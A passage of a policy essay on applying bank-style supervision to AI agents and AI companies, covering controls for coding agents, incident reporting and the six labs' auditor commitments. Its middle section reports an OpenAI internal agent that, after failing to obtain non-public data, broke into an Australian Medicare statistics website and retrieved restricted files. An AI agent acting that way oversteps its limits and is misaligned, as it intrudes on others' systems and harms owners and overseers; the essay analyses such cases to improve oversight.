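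Warren's argument is probably stronger for slow problems than for cyberattacks. A finding about future harm has to rest on current or reasonably foreseeable conditions, and an examiner can point to recent events to show that an attack is foreseeable. In October, for example, the security company CrowdStrike said that someone in China had probably used a Chinese-developed agent and Claude Code to hack South Korean banks. An examiner would find it harder to estimate the cost of a gradual decline in code review, in which each missed fault might cost little.

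An examiner can still raise such a decline as a supervisory observation, which the bank may ignore. PwC warns that a bank's managers and directors may overlook emerging problems if formal findings become rare. It suggests that banks set up a process for deciding which observations to act on. The invented bank could also require a senior manager to explain in writing any decision not to fix a weakness in code review.

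A document's label doesn't fully determine its force. For years, banks treated the 2011 model guidance as something close to a rule. The US Government Accountability Office later concluded that it was one for the purposes of the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress overturn agencies' rules, as American Banker recounts. Under the new limits, banks could instead give guidance little weight because they know examiners can seldom act on it. But banks' habits may change more slowly than the rules, particularly if they expect a later administration to be stricter.

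### The argument over AI checklists

The trade groups' letter was a reply to the FSB's draft sound practices for adopting AI, published in June 2026. National authorities may use the final version when they write their own guidance. The Bank Policy Institute and Institute of International Bankers support much of the draft, including the idea that controls should depend on the importance and risk of each use. They also welcome the FSB's acknowledgment that a bank may need to consider the consequences of not adopting AI.

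They fear that supervisors will turn the practices into rigid AI checklists. They think this would slow adoption and draw staff away from more serious risks, and that detailed requirements would soon be out of date. Banks would also face rules that their nonbank competitors would not. A payments company without a bank licence could let an agent release code under much lighter supervision, even though a fault in its software could hurt just as many people.

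The groups particularly object to recording every use of AI. They say this is unrealistic when vendors are adding AI to ancillary tools and may not think it worth mentioning. They would rather banks control what AI produces than keep exhaustive inventories.

That works fairly well for code, since a bank can test a change without knowing which tool wrote it, but less well for an agent's actions, because a bank can't limit the access of an agent it doesn't know about. A sensible compromise would be to keep a complete list of the tools that can run commands or reach confidential code, without trying to record every minor tool that uses AI, such as a spelling checker.

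The groups also doubt that banks can always have an exit plan. The FSB suggests that a plan might include using another AI provider or returning to manual work. The groups reply that few providers exist, and that a new provider's model may behave differently and bring new risks. Where a bank can't replace a vendor, they want supervisors to accept other protections, such as fallback controls and plans for offering a reduced service.

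This objection is stronger for some other kinds of AI than for coding agents. A bank that relies on AI to screen millions of payments for fraud can't quickly hand the work to people, whereas losing a coding agent mainly delays software changes.

Finally, the groups propose standard disclosures, such as an "AI Bill of Materials" that lists what goes into an AI product. They also ask US regulators to use their powers under the Bank Service Company Act to get more controls and information from vendors further up the supply chain. This request goes further than the May report by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other groups, which advised against relying on the Act for now.

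For a coding agent, such a list could name the model version, the companies that process the code and the date of the latest change. The groups are in effect asking for a checklist for vendors instead of banks. That makes some sense, because a vendor could fill it in once for many banks, as with the proposed common app.

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado law will require developers of AI that materially influences consequential decisions about people to tell the businesses that use it about its training data, known limitations and material updates. A bank might therefore receive notice when the model behind its lending software changes. The vendor of the bank's coding agent probably wouldn't have to give notice of changes to the agent's model, even if the agent had written the lending software.

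## What carries over to AI agents outside banking

A hospital or a city council can give an AI agent as much access as a bank can, but no examiner will ask who can switch the agent off. Most of the controls banks use would work there too. The outside pressure that keeps banks using them is harder to reproduce, as are the legal powers that force a reluctant company to hand over information.

### What each method needs

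Suppose a hospital's 12 developers use a coding agent to maintain its appointment-booking program. To rank the agent by reach, the hospital needs an up-to-date record of what the agent can read and change, which it can get from its own login and code-hosting systems without the vendor's help. If the hospital finds that the agent can also open patient records, it can remove that access the same day.

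An accountable owner needs the authority to stop the agent and enough knowledge to tell when to do it. If the hospital names a junior developer as the owner, but the head of outpatient services can insist that the agent keep running because the waiting list is long, the developer doesn't have that authority. A bank faces the same temptation to name an owner who can't stop the agent, but its examiner may ask when the owner last practised doing so, whereas the hospital would have to rely on its board to ask.

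Independent review requires a second person who understands the code and did not request the change. The hospital can manage this with its twelve developers, but a charity with two has no reviewer when one is on holiday. The charity might then hold back everything except urgent repairs and have the absent colleague review those after returning.

Controlled changes require a test copy of the program, a way to undo a release, and a pipeline that rejects unapproved changes. Ordinary code-hosting products provide much of this. However, the method also depends on being able to hold the agent's work before it takes effect. A code change can wait in a pull request, but a hospital agent that answers patients' messages sends its replies immediately. If it sent 2,000 messages a day and staff spent a minute checking each one first, the checks would take about 33 hours of staff time a day. The hospital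 would do better to limit what the agent may discuss, pass anything about symptoms to a nurse, and check a sample of the rest.

The Systemic Risk Centre (2025), a research centre at the London School of Economics, calls overlooking such differences a category error. A risk manager can treat AI as a model, software or a third-party service, and may force it into one of those frameworks because it seems "close enough". The danger is probably greater outside banking, where an organisation may copy a control without employing anyone who knows why banks have it.

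To run an exit test, an organization needs a substitute for the agent and must be willing to lose some work. The hospital can switch its agent off for a day and see whether the developers can still repair the booking program. The hospital doesn't need anyone's permission to do this, but nobody outside it will notice if it keeps postponing the test.

The hospital can't arrange on its own to be notified of incidents. If an incident happens at an AI company, somebody there has to detect it, have a reason to report it and know whom to tell.

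### What banks' supervisors can do

A bank needs a charter to operate, and each of the largest American banks has a dedicated team of supervisors who monitor it continuously. In *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?*, Tarullo (2026), a Harvard law professor and former Federal Reserve governor, explains that outsiders find it hard to see the risks in a bank's balance sheet and that some bank products can grow very quickly. Supervisors therefore get access to a bank's internal information and study how it manages risk.

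Leading AI companies are similarly opaque, because outsiders can't see what an agent does during internal tests or what an unreleased model can do. They might also be more open with a supervisor who kept their records confidential, as bank supervisors generally do. A company may be slower to look for near misses if it has to publish every one it finds.

Bank supervisors also have a range of penalties, which Congress took more than a century to build. Under the National Banking Act of the 1860s, the OCC could close a national bank that broke the Act's requirements. Closure was too drastic for a modest breach, so the OCC often didn't use this power. If a bank was careless without breaking the requirements, the OCC could demand a change but had no legal way to enforce the demand. In 1966, Congress let the banking agencies remove officials in some cases and order banks to stop unsafe practices.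 It added fines in 1978.

The US government's June 2026 export order, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models from all users, was closer to the older kind of power. A supervisor that could order one repair, and fine the company if it refused, could act on smaller problems without shutting off a widely used service.

An ordinary customer can imitate a little of this by contract. The hospital could withhold part of its payment if the vendor reported an incident late. But this works only with a company the hospital pays, and an agent can also break into the systems of an organisation that has no contract covering the agent's work.

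### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament. The internal agent lacked the safeguards typical of OpenAI's public models, and its task was to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into the website, which publishes statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

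OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. OpenAI said the agent had read parts of internal program files and created a small test file on the server, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

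OpenAI took 83 days to tell anyone in the Australian government, at least 29 of them after its own staff knew. Australia did not set AI companies a deadline for reporting such an incident. DORA requires banks to report within 24 hours of becoming aware, at the latest. Under a similar deadline, OpenAI would have had to send its notice by 13 August, four weeks earlier than it did.

A notification deadline would not have shortened the first 54 days, when OpenAI may not have known about the breach. To discover it sooner, the company would have needed to watch its agents more closely while they worked. An earlier notice could also have sat unread in the same inbox. If Australia sets a deadline for AI companies, it should also give them a contact who is on duty at night and at weekends, and decide in advance whom that person will call.

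Australia could not solve this by copying banks' incident rules word for word. Those rules place the main duty on the bank whose systems are affected, but Services Australia didn't know anything had happened. The American rule also requires a material disruption, and the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the direct implications of the breach minor. DORA's test for unauthorised access requires malice, but OpenAI said the incident was unintentional. A rule for AI companies would work better if it applied whenever an agent entered somebody else's system without permission, even if it did no harm.

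APRA, which supervises Australian banks, threatened enforcement over weak AI controls only seven weeks before the breach (Bloomberg Government, *Australia Regulator Threatens Enforcement for Poor AI Controls*, 2026). It could return to the firms it had examined to see whether they had improved, but no Australian authority had a comparable relationship with OpenAI.

The government now plans to create one. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a new regulator would be able to penalise AI companies that refuse independent checks of their models or fail to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents. Officials will also consider making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harmful conduct by a model it developed.

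The Australian government accepted a recommendation to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reporting, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The headline of The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) presents mandatory reporting as already decided. However, the review does not create a reporting duty or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026). New AI laws are due from 2027. Until the government defines "rapidly" in hours, an AI company could argue that reporting a breach after a month counts as rapid.

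### Proposals to supervise AI companies like banks

Some writers want to apply more of the bank oversight system to AI. In his September article, Patrick Harker argues that bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI. He led the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia from 2015 to 2025, according to American Banker's *Patrick T. Harker*, so he knows the template well. But his article is about banks' own use of AI, and examiners already have the right to enter banks and question them. A government would first have to give somebody that right over AI developers before the template could be used on them.

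*From Principles to Rules* (2024), an academic paper, proposes a law for companies that develop the most advanced models. The law would begin with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risks to an acceptable level, and regulators and independent third parties would closely oversee how developers complied. Before releasing a model, a developer might have to submit a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. Outside experts would test models for dangerous abilities and check whether companies had told the truth about their safety procedures.

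Regulators based at OpenAI could have asked in June how the company monitored its internal agents, though they might easily have missed one run among billions. They could also come to see problems the way the company does, particularly if they hoped to work there later. A government could reduce that danger by rotating its staff between companies and having someone elsewhere review their conclusions.

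*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) borrows from the rules that governments introduced after the 2008 financial crisis to protect the whole financial system as well as individual banks. One of the two parts of its proposal is a reporting pipeline from whoever finds a problem, through a coordinator, to the people who have to defend against it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI would have reported to a coordinator such as a national cyber agency, which could have alerted Services Australia and any other agency with the same weakness. That would have fixed the problem of the unread email fairly cheaply.

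The other part adapts the idea of buffers. A bank's main buffer is its capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses before depositors suffer, and a dollar of capital absorbs a dollar of loss whatever caused it. AI safety has no equivalent unit. Buffers may still be possible, because, as Tarullo points out, regulators can't measure a bank's risk of failure directly either and have to use substitutes such as its level of capital. But regulators can learn from many past bank failures, and there have been far fewer serious AI incidents to learn from.

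In *The Mythos Moment and What It Means for Banking*, written for the Consumer Bankers Association, Johnson says the existing frameworks address the right basic questions about how a model works, how people test it and who is accountable. Johnson wants less reliance on testing before launch and more on continuous monitoring, audits and automatic circuit breakers. Johnson also suggests applying the same principles to banks' nonbank competitors.

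### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that bank supervision has failed repeatedly. In spring 2023, Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank and First Republic collapsed, three of the four largest bank failures in US history at the time, before adjusting for inflation. Almost everyone put much of the blame on supervisors. Tarullo says reviews of the failures found weaknesses in supervision that had lasted for years under leaders appointed by both parties. He expects supervision to keep failing occasionally, even when its leaders want it to be strict.

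The 2008 crisis is a less clear example. Supervisors made mistakes, but Tarullo reports broad agreement that weak, outdated rules and the banks' own risk management were mainly to blame. This is not very reassuring for AI, where supervisors would have few detailed rules to apply. Bank examiners now have detailed rules on capital and liquidity, which show roughly how much risk society has decided to accept. AI supervisors would have to make more of those decisions alone.

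But a list of failures is a poor measure of what supervision achieves. Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks, so almost any bank failure can look partly like the supervisors' fault. The public also seldom hears about problems that examiners caught early. Supervision of AI companies should also be compared with current arrangements. In the Medicare case, the government depended on OpenAI to find the breach and decide when to disclose it.

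Another objection is that validation and examination can turn into paperwork. Agency leaders find it hard to tell whether an examiner has understood a bank, so they may require standard procedures. Tarullo warns that this can discourage judgment and burden banks with unnecessary demands. The Federal Reserve seems to share part of this concern. Bowman has encouraged examiners to emphasize documentation less, according to Basis Point Insight's *The Hidden Risks of Simplifying US Bank Supervision*.

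A supervisor can avoid some paperwork by asking for a demonstration. The hospital's board learns much more from watching staff try to stop the agent than from reading in a policy that they can. Some records are still essential. OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing records of past runs. Automatic logs take staff much less time than reports written for an examiner, and are probably more useful after an incident.

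The shortage of staff is a harder problem. A bank examination can take up to a dozen people six to twelve weeks (Systemic Risk Centre, 2025). At the upper end, that is 144 weeks of work, or about three years for one person. At that rate, a regulator would need 18 full-time examiners to examine six AI companies once a year, but 18,000 to examine 6,000 hospitals, charities and small businesses.

*From Principles to Rules* deals with this by reserving close oversight for developers of the most advanced models and recommending lighter treatment for the vast majority of AI systems. Small organisations would depend on safe defaults from their vendors, such as an agent that can't release its own changes. They could also borrow the questions that state bank supervisors have published for their examiners, but someone at the organisation would still have to understand the answers. An examiner overseeing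 the developer would not know that a hospital had given its agent access to patient records.

Even 18 good examiners may be hard to find, because a regulator would compete for them with the companies it examines. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked about the government's plans, "Where are those people in the plan?" Tarullo suggests that AI may eventually be the best remedy for the weaknesses of bank supervision. AI could also help an AI regulator search billions of agent runs, but the regulator would need to be careful about relying on a model made by the company it is examining.

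Bank-style supervision of AI in the United States would copy a system that the government is cutting back. The Federal Reserve announced plans in 2025 to reduce its supervision staff by 30%. A new AI supervisor could face similar cuts after a change of administration, so its powers would be more durable if Congress wrote them into law.

### The auditors that six AI companies have promised to hire

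The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 3 December 2026, the White House announced that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to deadlines for carrying out an accord they signed in September. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report, says that by 31 December each company will form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the remaining dates.

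The plan resembles the way banks check themselves. The staff who run a business are responsible for its risks, a separate risk team challenges them, and internal auditors check both and report to the board. Outside auditors and supervisors also examine the bank.

| At a bank | What the six companies have committed to | Main gap in the reported commitments |
|---|---|---|
| A risk team that challenges the business | An internal safety team by 31 December | No stated power to delay a release |
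| Written controls | A roadmap by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 | No common standard for all six |
| Internal audit | Nothing separate | Nobody inside the company to check the safety team |
| An external auditor | An auditor hired by 31 December | No date for finishing the work |
| A board committee that reviews risk and audit | An independent board committee that the company "will aim" to convene by 31 January 2027 | No firm duty to meet |
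| A supervisor | No equivalent | No power to demand records or punish a failure |

A bank's external auditor mainly checks the bank's accounts, using the same accounting and auditing standards as other firms' auditors. The AI companies' auditors will need to decide what a safe model is, or accept each company's own definition. If one company's minimum standard requires testing for a danger once a year and another's requires testing before every release, both companies could pass their audits. The companies also have to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due. This is reasonable if the auditors spend the month preparing, but less so if they help write the standards they will later audit against.

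Banks pay their own auditors too, which gives the auditors a reason not to upset their clients. To counter this, a public oversight board inspects the firms that audit listed American companies. The reported commitments include no similar oversight of AI auditors. They also don't require AI companies to show the results to the government or the public, so an auditor could find a serious weakness and tell only the company.

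AI companies also separate testing from internal review less than banks do. The OCC's November framework for examiners lists testing separately from internal audit and independent challenge, because a bank's testers can make mistakes or face pressure to approve a product. An AI company's safety team could have the same problems. An external auditor may find these problems but probably checks less often than an internal auditor would.

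The commitments could still do some good. A company that misses a public deadline will have to explain why, and an auditor who has seen several companies' controls can tell a company if its own are unusually weak. If the auditors finish useful work in 2027, a legislature could make the same tasks legal duties, with a common standard and a reporting deadline.

By 31 December, each company is to announce how it will introduce controls to make sure its models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". In the Medicare breach, such controls might have stopped OpenAI's agent in June, or at least alerted the company before August. But the reported commitments would not have required OpenAI to tell Services Australia.
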